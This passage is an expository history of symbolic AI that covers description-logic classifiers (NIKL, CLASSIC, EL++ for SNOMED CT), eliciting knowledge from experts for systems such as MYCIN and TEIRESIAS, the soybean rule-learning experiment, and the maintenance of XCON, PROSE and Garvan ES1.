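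Doyle and Patil's best evidence came from ABEL, a program for diagnosing disorders of the body's acids and salts. When Patil and two colleagues rewrote its knowledge base in NIKL, the classifier could handle fewer than a third of the concepts. ABEL had also shared some software with XPLAIN, a program that explained treatment with the heart drug digitalis, because both represented causes in the same way. NIKL could not express much of what the two programs needed, and their translators devised different workarounds, which made the programs incompatible. A second group reported similar trouble with NIKL and built a more expressive language. Doyle and Patil acknowledged that NIKL had been applied successfully to several limited tasks in language understanding, programming and planning. The two discouraging projects show that the losses could be large in medicine, but not how many concepts a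 typical knowledge base would lose.

Doyle and Patil also objected to separating definitions from facts about the world, as Brachman, Fikes and Levesque (1983) had done in *KRYPTON*. A treatable disease is easy to define as one that has a treatment, but whether a particular disease has a treatment is something people discover, not part of the disease's definition. Malaria became treatable when people discovered quinine, and its definition did not change. A classifier that used only definitions would not put malaria under "treatable disease" unless someone rewrote the definition of malaria to include having a treatment.

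They pointed out that NIKL's classifier could take exponential time in theory but was quick in practice, partly because many concepts were primitive and needed little comparison. They thought users would accept an occasional late or missing answer in return for being able to say what they meant, and proposed letting users interrupt a search that took too long.

### The builders' reply

Levesque and Brachman had considered incomplete classifiers and rejected them because a classifier that misses some consequences of a definition may give it a different meaning from the one its author intended. In *Subsumption in CLASSIC*, Borgida and Patel-Schneider (1994) made a practical version of this argument for CLASSIC, a deliberately restricted system. They argued that it is hard to tell users which inferences an incomplete classifier will draw. A user who finds no link between two concepts needs to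 know whether the definitions don't imply one or the program missed it.

This is a serious objection to stopping early, especially in a hierarchy too large to check by eye. But CLASSIC did not fully avoid the problem either. *Decidable Reasoning in Terminological KR Systems* points out that its reasoning was complete only under a non-standard interpretation of statements about individuals, and that complete reasoning under the standard one is intractable. CLASSIC's builders could tell users exactly what the program would infer, but its inferences differed from what a logician would expect.

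Doyle and Patil were right that the worst case is a poor guide to everyday speed. By the end of the 1990s, researchers had written classifiers for very expressive languages, which included "or", "not" and many other constructs. According to Baader and Küsters, these highly optimised programs performed very well in practice despite their poor worst-case speed.

### Why large terminologies use EL

Guaranteed speed became attractive again as knowledge bases grew. *Reasoning and Revision in Hybrid Representation Systems* (Nebel, 1990) cited knowledge bases of 850 and just over 1,500 concepts as examples of large ones. By 2008, SNOMED CT had about 311,000 concepts. Its maintainers have to reclassify it whenever they change it, and with that many definitions, even a few slow comparisons could delay the whole classification.

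EL is fast because it leaves out ALL. Its ∃site.Lung combines SOME with RESTR, the construct that had made FL intractable, but RESTR does not cause intractability in a language that cannot also describe all of something's sites or children. A program can classify an EL terminology by keeping, for each concept, a list of the concepts known to be above it and a list of the relationships it must have. Without trying alternatives, the program applies a few simple rules that only add entries to these lists, and stops when they add nothing new. The number of possible entries is at most roughly the square of the number of concepts for each kind of relationship, so the program finishes in polynomial time. It does so even when concepts are defined in terms of other defined concepts, a case in which even FL⁻ becomes slow.

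The constructs that remain suit much of medicine, where a typical definition gives a disease's general kind, location and cause. In *SNOMED reaching its adolescence*, Schulz, Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues (2008) recommended EL++, an extended version of EL, for SNOMED CT. They described description logics as a compromise between ontologists, who want to describe reality as fully as possible, and logicians, who know how much computation full logic requires.

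EL++ also handles one of Doyle and Patil's examples. A disease of the nephrons, which are parts of the kidney, is a kidney disease, but this doesn't follow from the definition of "part". In EL++ an author can state once that whatever is located in a part is also located in the whole, and the classifier applies this to every organ. Such statements are a restricted form of the role value maps that made KL-ONE undecidable. They don't make EL++ undecidable because a chain of relationships may appear on only one side of the statement.

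EL still cannot express many of the concepts on Doyle and Patil's list. Plain EL has no negation, so an author cannot define essential hypertension as hypertension without a known cause, or record that a doctor has ruled out pneumonia. Plain EL also has no "or", and it cannot express that two categories have no members in common, although EL++ can.

EL also does not allow exceptions, so an author has to leave out the jaundice that usually accompanies alcoholic hepatitis. Nor can it express degrees of belief, such as the 0.6 in MYCIN's Rule 85. An author can create a category for severe asthma, but the classifier treats membership as all or nothing. A diagnostic program that needs typical findings or weighed evidence has to store them elsewhere.

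Classifiers also have less to work with when concepts lack full definitions. Schulz and colleagues reported that half of SNOMED CT's concepts were primitive. Some of these, particularly in anatomy, are difficult or impossible to define. Others lacked definitions for no obvious reason. "Cessation of sedation", for example, had no connection to "sedation". EL could express that connection, so the gap came from unfinished work.

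### What a classifier cannot check

A classifier can draw conclusions only about its definitions. Nebel illustrated this with the question of whether any fathers exist. A classifier can work out that every father is a parent, but it cannot answer Nebel's question, because the answer depends on facts about the world.

The classifier also cannot detect an incorrect definition. If someone types "Liver" instead of "Lung" in statement 2 of the pneumonia example, the classifier will remove pneumonia and bacterial pneumonia from the lung diseases. It will also place both under liver diseases if the terminology defines that concept. These results follow from the definitions, and a faster or more complete classifier would produce them too.

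EL++ can expose some mistakes. If the terminology also states that nothing is both a liver disease and a lung disease, and another entry calls pneumonia a lung disease, the classifier can report that the statements conflict, but not which one is wrong. If a false statement conflicts with nothing else, the classifier gives no warning. Schulz and colleagues found that SNOMED CT listed bacteria as a kind of infectious agent, although some bacteria don't infect anyone. A classifier will apply that claim to every species listed under bacteria.

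## Getting knowledge out of experts

Neither inference engines nor classifiers can check the rules and definitions they are given, so both depend on the people who wrote the knowledge base. In the 1970s and 1980s, those people got most of their material by questioning specialists, and many came to see this as the slowest part of building an expert system. They disagreed about why. Some thought that experts had the knowledge in a usable form and that moving it into a program took too long. Others thought that much of an expert's skill had never been a set of rules, so interviews could not recover it in that form.

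### What a knowledge engineer did

*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the Stanford book on MYCIN, explains how the group worked. The engineer and the expert began by naming the relevant concepts and defining how they were related, which the chapter describes as the most difficult stage. The engineer had to learn enough medicine to ask sensible questions, and the expert had to learn the consequences of writing a fact in one form rather than another. Experts also tend to simplify when they talk to a novice, and according to the chapter, the vocabulary they use for this is probably inadequate for solving hard problems.

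Once the two had agreed on a vocabulary, the knowledge base grew quickly. A long period of testing and correction followed, in which they repeated the same steps:

1. The expert proposes a new rule or a change to an old one.
2. The engineer edits the knowledge base.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to check that the advice is still right.
4. If an old case now goes wrong, the two discuss it and return to step 1.
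5. The expert tries new cases, looking for mistakes.
6. If many new cases go well, they stop. Otherwise they return to step 1.

By 1974 MYCIN could accept a rule typed in something close to English. In the chapter's example, the user enters a rule that an anaerobic, gram-negative rod found in the blood is probably a *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 9 out of 10, if it probably entered the body through the gut. MYCIN split "gram-negative rod" into one condition about the stain and another about the shape, converted the 9 to 0.9, and printed its version for the user to approve. The MYCIN group also kept a library of test cases, which the computer ran overnight, recording any advice that had changed.

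Many later teams worked in a similar but looser way. They built a rough prototype early and let the expert find fault with it because, as Shadbolt explains, experts find it easier to criticise a working program than to specify one in advance.

### The bottleneck

The Stanford group building DENDRAL was already calling the acquisition of knowledge from experts a bottleneck in 1970. The program had to fit into 64K of memory, so the group gave it only the facts they expected it to need, and new test cases kept exposing gaps. Filling a gap could mean rewriting code. The atomic weight of carbon, for example, was inside a Lisp function called WEIGHT, which someone had to rewrite whenever a new element or isotope came up. After the group moved such facts into tables, adding one was trivial. They separated facts from code further in MYCIN, and wrote that this simplified acquisition, "but not to the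 extent we had hoped".

Feigenbaum, who described knowledge engineering as an art, argued that acquiring knowledge was a general bottleneck for expert systems. If a program's power comes from its knowledge, progress depends on how fast people can supply it, and the work is slow when two scarce specialists, the domain expert and the knowledge engineer, must do it by hand.

Published labor estimates support him, within limits. Davis wrote in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) that assembling a knowledge base by hand could take several person-years. INTERNIST-I had taken 15 person-years by 1982. PUFF took less than half a person-year, but it was small and reused MYCIN's inference engine. None of these figures measures interviewing alone. In MYCIN's early years, its developers spent much of their time changing the program so that it could use new kinds of knowledge the experts had suggested.

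Some of the difficulty also came from the rules. The MYCIN group had assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the others or learning how the program would use it. Both assumptions were wrong for some experts. To choose a certainty factor, these experts wanted to see similar rules, so they could judge whether the new evidence was stronger than one finding and weaker than another. Sometimes they also needed to know how the rule would affect the whole consultation. Even a perfectly articulate expert would have had this difficulty, because it arose from how MYCIN combined its rules.

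### Tools for faster transfer

Davis wrote a program called TEIRESIAS to take over some of the engineer's work. He thought of the expert as a teacher who gives a student problems, finds out why the student went wrong and supplies the missing fact. TEIRESIAS let a doctor teach MYCIN directly in this way.

In his main example, MYCIN lists *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as possible causes of a patient's blood infection. The expert says that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two other organisms should. TEIRESIAS starts with *Pseudomonas* and displays the rule responsible, which applies when the organism's category is unknown. The expert replies that the program should have been able to work out the category, enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then finds the two rules that could have concluded this and marks the condition that failed in each. One of these conditions is that the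 infection was acquired in hospital. The expert confirms that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule must be missing.

TEIRESIAS now prompts the expert for a rule that would identify the category in this patient, so the expert no longer has to "discuss bacteremia", as Davis puts it. The expert types two conditions, that the patient has a primary infection of the blood and that the culture came from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS interprets English almost word by word and turns these into four conditions. Some of them are wrong, and the expert corrects those in a text editor.

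Davis had created this fault by deleting a working rule, so the example shows that TEIRESIAS could guide someone to a gap when the program already had the right concepts and lacked only one rule. It was not designed for the earlier, harder stage of choosing those concepts. Davis acknowledged that he assumed a sound inference engine, a suitable representation and an expert who could learn to think in its terms. The infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely, although the group considered the experiment highly successful and built much of it into EMYCIN.

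ROGET, a program that James Bennett described in 1983, addressed the choice of concepts, but only for systems built with EMYCIN. Because these systems all reasoned from evidence to conclusions in a similar way, ROGET could question an expert about the parts that any of them would need, such as the objects in the subject area, the goal of the system and the available evidence. It also came with a few general distinctions, such as the one between "hard" evidence from laboratory instruments and "soft" evidence that people report. A tool built around one problem-solving method can guide an expert much better than a blank editor can, but it is of little use for a problem that needs another method.

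In a repertory grid interview, the expert compares cases instead of stating rules. The psychologist George Kelly developed the technique in the 1950s to study how people see one another, and it became one of the standard elicitation techniques that researchers turned into software. The expert considers three items at a time and says how two are alike and the third is different. Given three plant diseases, an expert might say that powdery mildew and downy mildew both produce a visible growth on the leaf and that brown spot does not. The expert then rates every disease on that feature. If two diseases end up with identical ratings, the program prompts the expert for a feature that distinguishes them. Comparing cases is easier than composing general rules, but a grid contains only the items someone thought to include, and the ratings do not explain why a feature goes with a disease.

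### Whether experts follow rules

All these tools rest on the assumption that an expert can supply the missing knowledge when asked the right question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, rejected this assumption. In 1986 he and his brother Stuart argued that people rely on rules mainly while they are learning. A new driver changes gear at a set speed, whereas an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without consulting a rule. Experts pressed for their rules will tend to recall the ones they learned as beginners, and a program that follows those rules will perform below the experts' level.

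In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None managed it from published articles alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one working. The scientists with working lasers had left things out of their articles unintentionally, because they did not know everything their success depended on.

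MYCIN's success in the meningitis test is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules must perform worse than specialists. But MYCIN worked from summaries written by doctors who had already examined the patient and noticed what mattered. Collins argued that users of expert systems routinely supply these skills without realizing it.

Brian Gaines, who helped found a long-running series of workshops on knowledge acquisition, came to accept much of this criticism. In *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000), he recalls chairing a British meeting in the early 1980s at which eminent psychologists told enthusiastic computer scientists that modelling human expertise was unlikely to work. He thinks the everyday phrase "having knowledge" misled people into picturing a substance that an engineer could move from a head to a machine. We see only that an expert performs well, and we infer that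 something inside the expert must account for it.

Gaines also argues that people within a profession explain their decisions largely to train others. An explanation can do this well even if it does not describe how the expert now decides, so an engineer who records it as a rule may have a poor account of the expert's judgement.

By 1989 Clancey, who had analyzed MYCIN's rules, held a similar view. Gaines quotes him as calling knowledge "a capacity to behave adaptively within an environment". On this account, a set of rules is a model of that capacity. For example, MYCIN's alcoholic rule required the patient to be over 17 to keep the program from asking a silly question, and we have no reason to think that any doctor diagnosed meningitis by checking this condition. MYCIN's developers made it up for the program, and their agreement on it would not make it a record of anyone's reasoning.

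The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent an extended period among the people who built expert systems. In *Engineering Knowledge*, Forsythe (1993) examined how they produced knowledge, and in a second article she examined how they described their own jobs. They used the word "work" selectively, leaving out much of what they did. Forsythe argued that they were equally selective when they studied experts, so parts of an expert's practice never reached the knowledge base. She connected this to the systems' tendency to fail abruptly on problems outside their coverage, or, in the builders' phrase, to "fall off the knowledge cliff". The builders considered this a purely technical problem, but Forsythe thought that their unstated assumptions about what counts as work and as knowledge also contributed to it.

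Fieldwork is good evidence of how omissions come about, but not of how many failures they caused. Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, objects that Forsythe focused too narrowly on the engineers. Any representation commits its users to certain kinds of objects and ways of reasoning, which biases what they can record. INTERNIST-I's tree allowed each disease only one parent, which biased how mononucleosis could be recorded, and better interviews would not have helped. Forsythe's explanation instead suits gaps where nobody recognised that there was anything to record.

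### KADS and model building

Bob Wielinga, Joost Breuker and others developed KADS (Knowledge Acquisition and Domain Structuring) in a European research project. The method rested on the idea that if a knowledge base is a model, its builders can decide in advance what kind of model they need. Shadbolt considered KADS the most thorough framework available in 1989. One of its seven principles was that engineers should introduce a model of how the knowledge is structured as early as possible and use it to interpret what the expert says. In rapid prototyping, by contrast, the structure emerged through successive corrections.

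Wielinga and Breuker divided expertise into four kinds of knowledge. MYCIN's subject can illustrate them:

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | Example from diagnosing infections |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Concepts and the relations between them | *E. coli* is a gram-negative rod |
| Inference | How pieces of knowledge combine to solve a type of problem | Findings suggest a class of infection, which the program then narrows |
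| Task | Goals, subgoals and their order | Establish that the patient has meningitis before asking which bacterium caused it |
| Strategic | What to do when the data are incomplete or a solution fails | Decide how to proceed if no culture results are available |

MYCIN's rules mixed several of these together, whereas a KADS engineer would ask about each one separately. Diagnosis, design and planning are likely to need different inference structures, so an engineer who has identified the type of problem already knows a good deal about what to ask.

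The division does not make experts more aware of what they do. Shadbolt notes that experts in some fields may have no real idea what strategy they are following, while those in others are very conscious of it. He also could not point to proof that a disciplined method produces better systems. Researchers had only recently begun to test the claims made for different acquisition techniques.

### What practitioners replied

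Practitioners could answer that a program can be useful without reproducing an expert's thinking. Gaines cites a system that monitored fermentation tanks at a plant owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, in place of a specialist named Phil. Within a few weeks, Phil was satisfied that it reliably reached the conclusions he would have drawn from the same data. The system, which colleagues called "Phil in a box", saved him 40 hours a month and paged him or an assistant whenever it found a problem or its conclusion was uncertain. Phil took early retirement in 1993, and many of the plant's other experienced staff also retired.

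This is the company's own account of a success, and the task suited the method. The data came from instruments, and someone with judgement was on call for the doubtful cases. Gaines thought expert systems were most likely to work in such restricted roles, and in areas where people already follow written rules for much of what they do, such as operating manuals or government codes. But he noted that written rules are rarely complete, so engineers have to ask the people who apply them how they fill the gaps. He also favoured rules with exceptions, including the ripple-down rules of the Garvan project, because an expert can add an exception when the system gets a case wrong, rather than having to foresee the case.

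Gaines also pointed out that critics could hold human experts to too high a standard. He quoted the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who concluded from a survey of experiments that people do not assess uncertainty in a logically coherent way. An engineer who copied an expert's estimates would copy that incoherence too. In many jobs, though, experts act on imperfect information, see what happens and adjust, so their first judgement need not be the best one. A program that gives advice only once cannot adjust in this way.

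Gaines nevertheless conceded that the large-scale transfer of expertise that had excited industry in the 1980s "has failed to materialize".

### Learning rules from examples

A program might be able to learn from experts' decisions even when the experts can't explain how they make them. Michalski and Chilausky (1980) tested this at the University of Illinois by producing two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made diagnoses, and a learning program called AQ11 produced the other from cases that pathologists had already diagnosed. The experiment covered 15 diseases, with 290 cases for learning and 340 for testing.

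Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983), explain how the resulting system, PLANT/ds, used both sets. The pathologists distinguished signs that were important for a diagnosis from signs that merely supported it, so the team gave the first group 80 per cent of a rule's score and the second group 20 per cent. Suppose a field has mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in August, with normal rainfall and temperature. The rule for powdery mildew has three important signs: the time of year, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper surface. All are present. Of its two supporting signs, the temperature fits but the rainfall does not. The score is

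0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The other details of this field give downy mildew a score of 0.79. PLANT/ds ignored diseases that scored below 0.65 and listed the rest if they were within 0.2 of the top score, so it would diagnose powdery mildew and list downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew were on the lower surface, powdery mildew would drop below 0.65 and downy mildew would rise to 0.9.

AQ11's rules took the form of alternative combinations of observations, and they performed better:

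| Result on 340 test cases | Expert-written rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The learned rules ranked the right disease first in about 332 cases and the expert-written rules in about 244. The gap almost disappears if we count the right disease anywhere on the list, because the pathologists' rules usually listed it but often scored another disease higher. The pathologists may have been unable to say how they weighed the signs. The team's formula may also have lost something they did say, since it used the same 80 and 20 per cent in every rule. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The team also chose the scoring method and cut-off for each set of rules by trial, which could have made either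 set look better than it was.

Ben-David and Mandel point out that AQ11 used background knowledge from experts, so the experiment compared pure interviewing with a mixture of interviewing and learning. People had also chosen the observations. Michalski and colleagues wanted features that a grower could report without a microscope, and they arranged some of the possible answers in small hierarchies. "Leaf spots present", for example, was divided into spots with and without yellow halos, so either kind would satisfy a rule that required only leaf spots. AQ11 wrote the rules, but people had first settled the vocabulary, which the Stanford group had found to be the hardest part.

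Around 1990 Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to rework the comparison using the soybean cases from a public archive. According to her notes, included in *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992), she could not reproduce the published results for the expert-written rules by hand, even for a simple rule such as the one for brown stem rot. In 144 of the archived cases, the plant was recorded as having a normal stem but also as having fallen over, which the coding scheme counted as an abnormality. Someone had apparently swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". Reversing them left only four such contradictions. After she corrected these and other errors, the rules wrongly suggested brown stem rot 73 fewer times, but their average success in identifying diseases rose only from 82.9 to 83.0 per cent.

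The rules also had problems. The expert-written rule for one root rot called for below-normal rainfall, yet all ten archived cases had above-normal rainfall. For Phyllosticta leaf spot, the expert-written rule required normal or higher rainfall, while the rule learned by AQ11 required normal or lower. Michalski sent Edwards a second set of cases, which matched the expert's rule, while the archived cases matched AQ11's. She could not determine which was right. She suspected that the archive held a variant of the original data. Her difficulties therefore do not refute the published scores, but they leave the scores without independent confirmation.

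Ben-David and Mandel knew of no one who had repeated the experiment with another subject, other experts or another learning program. In a related case, according to Gaines, standard learning methods could by 1995 pronounce written English better than DECtalk, a program with hand-written rules and exceptions. But pronunciation has a limited set of inputs and many examples with known answers, which medicine and engineering often lack.

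Learned rules also had limits that a high test score could hide. AQ11 searched for features that distinguished the diseases in its examples. One of its two alternative descriptions of purple seed stain requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, and does not mention the colour purple. That was enough to distinguish the disease from the others in the study. But a soybean plant with an unlisted disease that affected only its seeds could also match the description, and PLANT/ds would report purple seed stain.

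## Keeping a growing rule base correct: XCON and Garvan ES1

The soybean experiment scored its rules against a fixed set of cases. XCON, which configured computers for DEC, and Garvan ES1, which interpreted thyroid tests in Sydney, were in daily use for years, and people had to keep changing their rules. XCON's rules had to keep up with DEC's changing products, but Garvan ES1 needed constant correction even though thyroid disease stayed the same.

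### How XCON configured a computer

DEC let its customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the VAX computers it sold were one of a kind. Before a factory could assemble one, someone had to check that the order was complete and work out where every part would go. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started work on a program to do this in December 1978. He called it R1, and DEC later renamed it XCON.

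Some of the constraints were intricate. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the box that held a computer's backplanes, the units that circuit boards plug into. A box had room for five backplanes with four slots each. A nine-slot backplane could usually replace two of these, but not the second and third, because those two positions drew power from different regulators and every board in a backplane had to use the same regulator.

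XCON used forward chaining, which starts from the known facts and works towards a result, the reverse of MYCIN's method. It kept the facts in a working memory, which held descriptions of the parts on the order and of the configuration so far. The program then repeated a cycle:

1. Match: find every rule whose conditions the facts in working memory satisfy.
2. Choose: select one of these rules.
3. Act: fire the rule, which means carrying out its actions. These usually add, change or delete facts.

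The changed facts satisfied different rules, so the next cycle could continue the work. A typical order took about 1,000 steps and two and a half minutes of computer time.

One early rule applies when the program is placing circuit boards, has picked a board that connects terminals and has found a backplane with enough free slots, but has not yet found space for it on the cabinet's panel. The rule then switches the program to the subtask of checking the panel. Its first condition names the current subtask and so controls the order of the work, as the opening conditions of MYCIN's meningitis rules did.

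Several rules matched on almost every cycle, and often it made no difference which one fired first. When the order mattered, McDermott relied on a strategy built into OPS, the rule language he used. If one rule matched all the facts that another did and at least one more, OPS fired the rule that matched more facts, on the assumption that it was meant for that special case. McDermott had expected the program to propose arrangements and reject the bad ones, but he found that if it handled the components in the right order, it never had to undo a step.

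XCON stored its component descriptions in a separate database. By 1980 it covered 420 components, with about eight properties each. The entry for one disk drive, for example, gave its size, its voltage and the circuit module it required. The database sorted components into 15 classes, such as cabinets, cables and backplanes, and recorded a more specific type for each one. This classification was the nearest thing XCON had to a concept hierarchy. If a new component resembled existing ones, a maintainer could add it as a database entry without writing a rule.

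### Accuracy and savings

In autumn 1979, DEC gave XCON its 50 most recent orders, and six experts checked the results. They found 12 mistakes, as McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years*. All were easy to fix, and ten were in details that the people who configured DEC's systems did not normally work out.

DEC then expected XCON to configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly, but from May to December 1980 factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the data given to the program, and mistakes by the person reporting. An even split would mean that wrong or missing rules caused problems in roughly 16 per cent of orders, and wrong component descriptions in another 8 per cent. McDermott's explanation was that the test had covered only a tiny fraction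 of the possible orders.

By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders and its accuracy had risen to 95 to 98 per cent, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page. The page also repeats an unattributed estimate that XCON was saving DEC $25 million a year. DEC's own figure of more than $40 million included a related system, so the two need not conflict.

### Why the rules kept changing

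McDermott recorded XCON's growth up to the end of 1980. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* gives a later count from inside DEC, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives one from three years later.

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | A prototype that could configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for DEC's test |
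| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten at Carnegie Mellon |
| December 1980 | 850 | Extended to new tasks |
| 1984 | 2,500 | In use for all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

The first increase surprised McDermott, because it meant that XCON needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. He had added the rules piecemeal, as experts pointed out mistakes, and many overlapped. When his group rewrote the program in 1980, they dropped about 100 rules that tested whether a goal had been reached and 50 that looked up component data. They saved another 150 by merging and simplifying rules, and added about 50 new ones. McDermott concluded that a knowledge base built this way becomes convoluted, and that XCON would probably need more than one rewrite.

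Only about 100 of the 350 rules added in the second half of 1980 filled gaps that the problem reports had exposed. The others let XCON do new jobs, such as planning the layout of a customer's computer room. One of these jobs arose from a misunderstanding about how the factories worked. About a fifth of orders lacked a necessary component, and XCON added it, as McDermott had intended. But the factories preferred to assemble what the customer had ordered while they asked about the missing component. McDermott and two DEC engineers therefore made XCON configure these orders a second time, leaving out any part that depended on a missing one. This took less than a person-month and hardly affected the existing rules. At 500 to 850 rules, XCON was still easy to extend.

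By 1987, Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but reported that the system was becoming harder to change. If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, maintainers handle about 12 changes every working day.

DEC would have had to do most of this work whatever representation it chose. A configurer has to keep up with its company's products, because nobody can use it to order a component it does not cover. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, by Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, describes a system at AT&T that stored its knowledge quite differently from XCON. For some products, that knowledge still changed nearly as fast as XCON's, which DEC said changed by 40 to 50 per cent a year.

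Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest expense of an expert system. Some of the cost came from training. Most of DEC's engineers knew little about AI and none knew the language XCON used, so they needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take the system over.

### How a new rule can stop an old one

The choice of representation did affect how difficult each change was. Suppose a much simpler configurer has three rules:

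- **Rule A:** If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a note of a missing controller to working memory.
- **Rule B:** If there is a note of a missing controller, add a controller to the order.
- **Rule C:** If there is a note of a missing controller, send the sales office a warning that the order is incomplete.

When a customer orders a disk drive without a controller, rule A fires, and then B and C fire in either order. Now suppose the company starts selling drives to people who are extending a computer they already own and who may not need another controller. A maintainer adds a fourth rule:

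- **Rule D:** If there is a note of a missing controller and the order is for an extension, delete the note.

On an extension order, rule A fires as before, and B, C and D all match. D matches the same note as B and C, plus the fact that the order is for an extension, so OPS treats D as the special case and fires it first. D deletes the note, so B and C no longer match. The maintainer wanted to stop B from adding an unnecessary controller, but deleting the note also stops C, so the sales office receives no warning and will not check whether the customer really has a controller. Nobody edited C, and its text does not refer to D.

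The maintainer could have added "and the order is not for an extension" to rule B instead, without affecting C. But to see why this was better, the maintainer would have needed to know that C used the same note. This is obvious in a set of four rules, but discovering it among 6,200 could take a long search.

*Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes this problem in a program that converted astronomers' observing proposals into data for scheduling the telescope. The program was written in OPS5, as XCON was after its 1980 rewrite. Eight months after the program went into operation, its original developer handed it over to a programmer who had little experience of it. Its files grouped the rules by function, so the new programmer could find similar rules to copy but could not see what else a new rule might affect.

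Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed, but had not yet built, a tool that would link each rule that creates a fact to every rule with a condition the fact could match. In the example, it would link rule A to B, C and D. Before adding a rule that deletes the note, a maintainer could look up the other rules linked to A and check each one. The tool would show only which rules might be affected, because the actual result depends on the data.

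They also proposed measuring how entangled a rule base is by dividing the number of links by the square of the number of rules. A value of 1 would mean that any rule could interfere with any other. XCON would have needed about 38 million links to reach that value in 1987.

### The rewrite in RIME

DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it. Yen and colleagues, who called XCON's maintenance "a nightmare", drew on DEC's work to explain one of the main difficulties, which is that a rule's function in a large system is usually left implicit. Clancey had found a similar problem in MYCIN. DEC also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise, because the products had become too complex for one person to maintain all the knowledge about them.

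Yen and colleagues' system, CLASP, lets a programmer state a rule's function. The programmer names an operation, such as displaying a car's status, and then writes methods for it. One method might warn of low tyre pressure and another of low brake fluid. The programmer also specifies how the program should choose when several methods apply. A driver needs both warnings, so here the program should carry out every method that applies, but for another operation it might use only the most specific. OPS5 had two built-in strategies to choose from, and a programmer could not write a different one.

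In *RIME*, Bachant (1988) describes the DEC project as a programming methodology for knowledge engineers and a first step towards a tool that would acquire knowledge automatically. DEC was not ready to design such a tool because its understanding of XCON's task still appeared incomplete, even though XCON had by then been doing that task every day for years. XCON's rules produced good configurations but did not give the people who maintained them a clear account of the problem.

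Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier XCON would be to maintain in RIME while DEC was still writing the new version, so they were predicting from the design rather than comparing maintenance costs before and after. Six years later, Wright and colleagues wrote that DEC had needed special techniques to make maintenance easier and more cost-effective. That statement confirms why DEC adopted the techniques, but not how much they saved.

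### AT&T's configurator

AT&T's PROSE system put product knowledge in a concept hierarchy with a classifier. It used C-Classic, a C implementation of the CLASSIC language, and Wright and colleagues believed PROSE was the first successful product built on a language descended from KL-ONE. One product it configured was a switching system with up to nine equipment racks. There were 13 types of rack, each with up to four shelves of electronics, and perhaps more than 100,000 possible configurations.

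The knowledge base described each kind of shelf by the values its attributes could take. One shelf had seven slots shared by two kinds of circuit pack, one to carry signals and one to monitor them, so the number of signal packs could not exceed seven minus the number of monitoring packs. If an engineer entered five signal packs and three monitoring packs, the program would report a contradiction, because three monitoring packs left room for only four signal packs. AT&T could use the same descriptions to generate an order or to check one a customer had drawn up by hand.

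PROSE still had rules, but each one belonged to a concept and added a further description to any item the classifier placed under that concept. Because these rules only added information, a new one could not silently disable an old one the way rule D did. If their results conflicted, the program could detect the contradiction.

Wright and colleagues reported that these checks had "a very beneficial effect" on maintainability and on the quality of the output. They also found that product experts could read the definitions with a little help and point out misunderstandings. This was the developers' judgement of their own system, not a measurement of hours or errors. They also reported that getting a specification for the switching system to the factory usually took 7 to 14 days before PROSE, which could deliver one "at the push of a button".

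The subject was also well suited to strict definitions, because the engineers who designed the equipment had specified in official drawings which parts could go together. C-Classic could not fully express "or" or "not", which Doyle and Patil had considered a serious loss for medicine, but AT&T's developers had no major problems with this limit. Some constraints still had to come from people, because marketing staff had imposed them and nobody could derive them from the equipment's structure.

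### Garvan ES1

Garvan ES1's maintainers had much less reason than XCON's to expect constant change. The system went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year, all of thyroid tests. It eventually grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain. Paul Compton, one of its developers, reported that there was always one more essential change to make. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites this as evidence that a knowledge base may never settle into a final form, even when its subject is stable.

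Compton and Jansen traced the difficulty to the way experts explain their decisions. In their view, experts justify why a decision is correct but never report how they reached it, and the justification depends on the situation in which someone asks for it.

Suppose a rule reports an underactive thyroid whenever a patient has low thyroxine, the main hormone the thyroid produces, and high TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. A doctor sees this comment on one patient's report and says the report should suggest a higher dose of thyroxine instead. When the engineer asks why, the doctor answers that the patient already takes thyroxine tablets.

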